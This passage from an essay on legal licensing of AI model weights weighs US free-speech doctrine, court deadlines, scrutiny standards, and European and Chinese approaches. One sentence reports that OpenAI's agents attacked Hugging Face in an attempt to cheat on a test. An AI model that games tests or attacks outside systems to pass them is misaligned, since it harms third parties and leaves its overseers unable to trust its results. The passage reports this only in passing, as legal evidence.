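The agency would have to prove that the model was dangerous, whereas in aviation and drug regulation the company must show that its product is safe. Mark and Scher describe approval for AI in the same way as aviation and drug approval, although they also say that the government must justify a refusal. Congress could try to reconcile the two burdens of proof by requiring the company to hand over the model and its test results, while still requiring the agency to persuade a judge. The company could then publish in doubtful cases, which many supporters of licensing would find unacceptable. Maryland's censors could at least rely on obscenity, an established category that the Constitution doesn't protect. No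 court has defined a category of unprotected weights, so Congress would have to describe the danger precisely.

The agency would also have to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, whereas a licenser under the Act of 1662 could refuse by doing nothing. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance that gave the city 50 to 57 days to go to court. If Congress adopted the 30-day limit from President Trump's voluntary review, the agency would have to act by 31 March.

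That might be short enough, since testing a model takes longer than watching a film. The Court suggested in 1965 that exhibitors could submit films well before their planned opening. AI companies could also submit models early, but only if they stopped changing them after submission.

The company would have to keep the weights private while the case was in court. This safeguard suits weights because a temporary ban would preserve the existing situation, and nobody could undo a mistaken release. It is a poor fit for the Fable 5 order because the Commerce Department took away a model that people were already using, without first asking a judge or setting an end date.

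Finally, the court would have to decide quickly. On Maryland's timetable, the company would get a first ruling in July and final permission in September. The model could easily be out of date by then, since Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5's general score in less than five months. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a better example. That law required a hearing within a day after the parties filed their arguments and a decision within two days after the hearing ended.

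Few judges could understand a classified hacking test in two days. In *The Progressive*, Warren had less than three weeks and rejected a suggestion to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. A specialised court with technical staff would do better, but if it heard the evidence in secret, independent researchers couldn't check the government's claims.

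Congress might not need all these safeguards. The Court has allowed looser procedures for permits that don't depend on what people say, such as permits for large events in a public park. A judge could treat a model licence the same way if they saw it as a rule about hacking tools. Even then, a vague standard would be open to legal challenge, and a law against "harmful" models would repeat Parliament's mistake of using a term as vague as "offensive" to ban books.

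### How good the government's reason must be

A law that restricted speech without a good enough reason would be unconstitutional even if its procedures were good. If a law targets speech because of its content, American courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict little more than it needs to. If the law regulates something else and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which an important reason is enough and the government needn't choose the least restrictive method.

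A hacking test looks like the second kind of rule, because the tester checks whether an attack works. A test for biological weapons is harder to classify. The tester would have to read the model's answers and fail those that contained useful instructions, so a court might apply strict scrutiny.

The government could still win. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The government didn't have to show that either one was about to attack the United States. If it could forbid that teaching, it could probably stop a company from publishing a model that gives terrorists working instructions for making a pathogen.

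Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. They wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the government could now show a judge a real incident. But that attack was an attempt to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than the catastrophe a licence would be meant to prevent.

### Outside the United States

The First Amendment applies only in the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers Britain and most of Europe, protects free expression but expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the Convention doesn't forbid prior restraints, though judges must examine them with great care. If Britain's Parliament passed a new licensing law, a court could declare it incompatible with the Convention but couldn't strike it down.

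In a 2024 comparison of other countries' AI rules, Paradis reported that Japan relied on guidelines and avoided direct regulation. China banned AI answers that damage the country's image or undermine social stability, and its officials reviewed both training data and answers. Developers there removed sensitive material before training and kept lists of banned words, including "Winnie the Pooh".

An American company could therefore win a First Amendment case at home and still need the Chinese government's permission to offer the same model in China.
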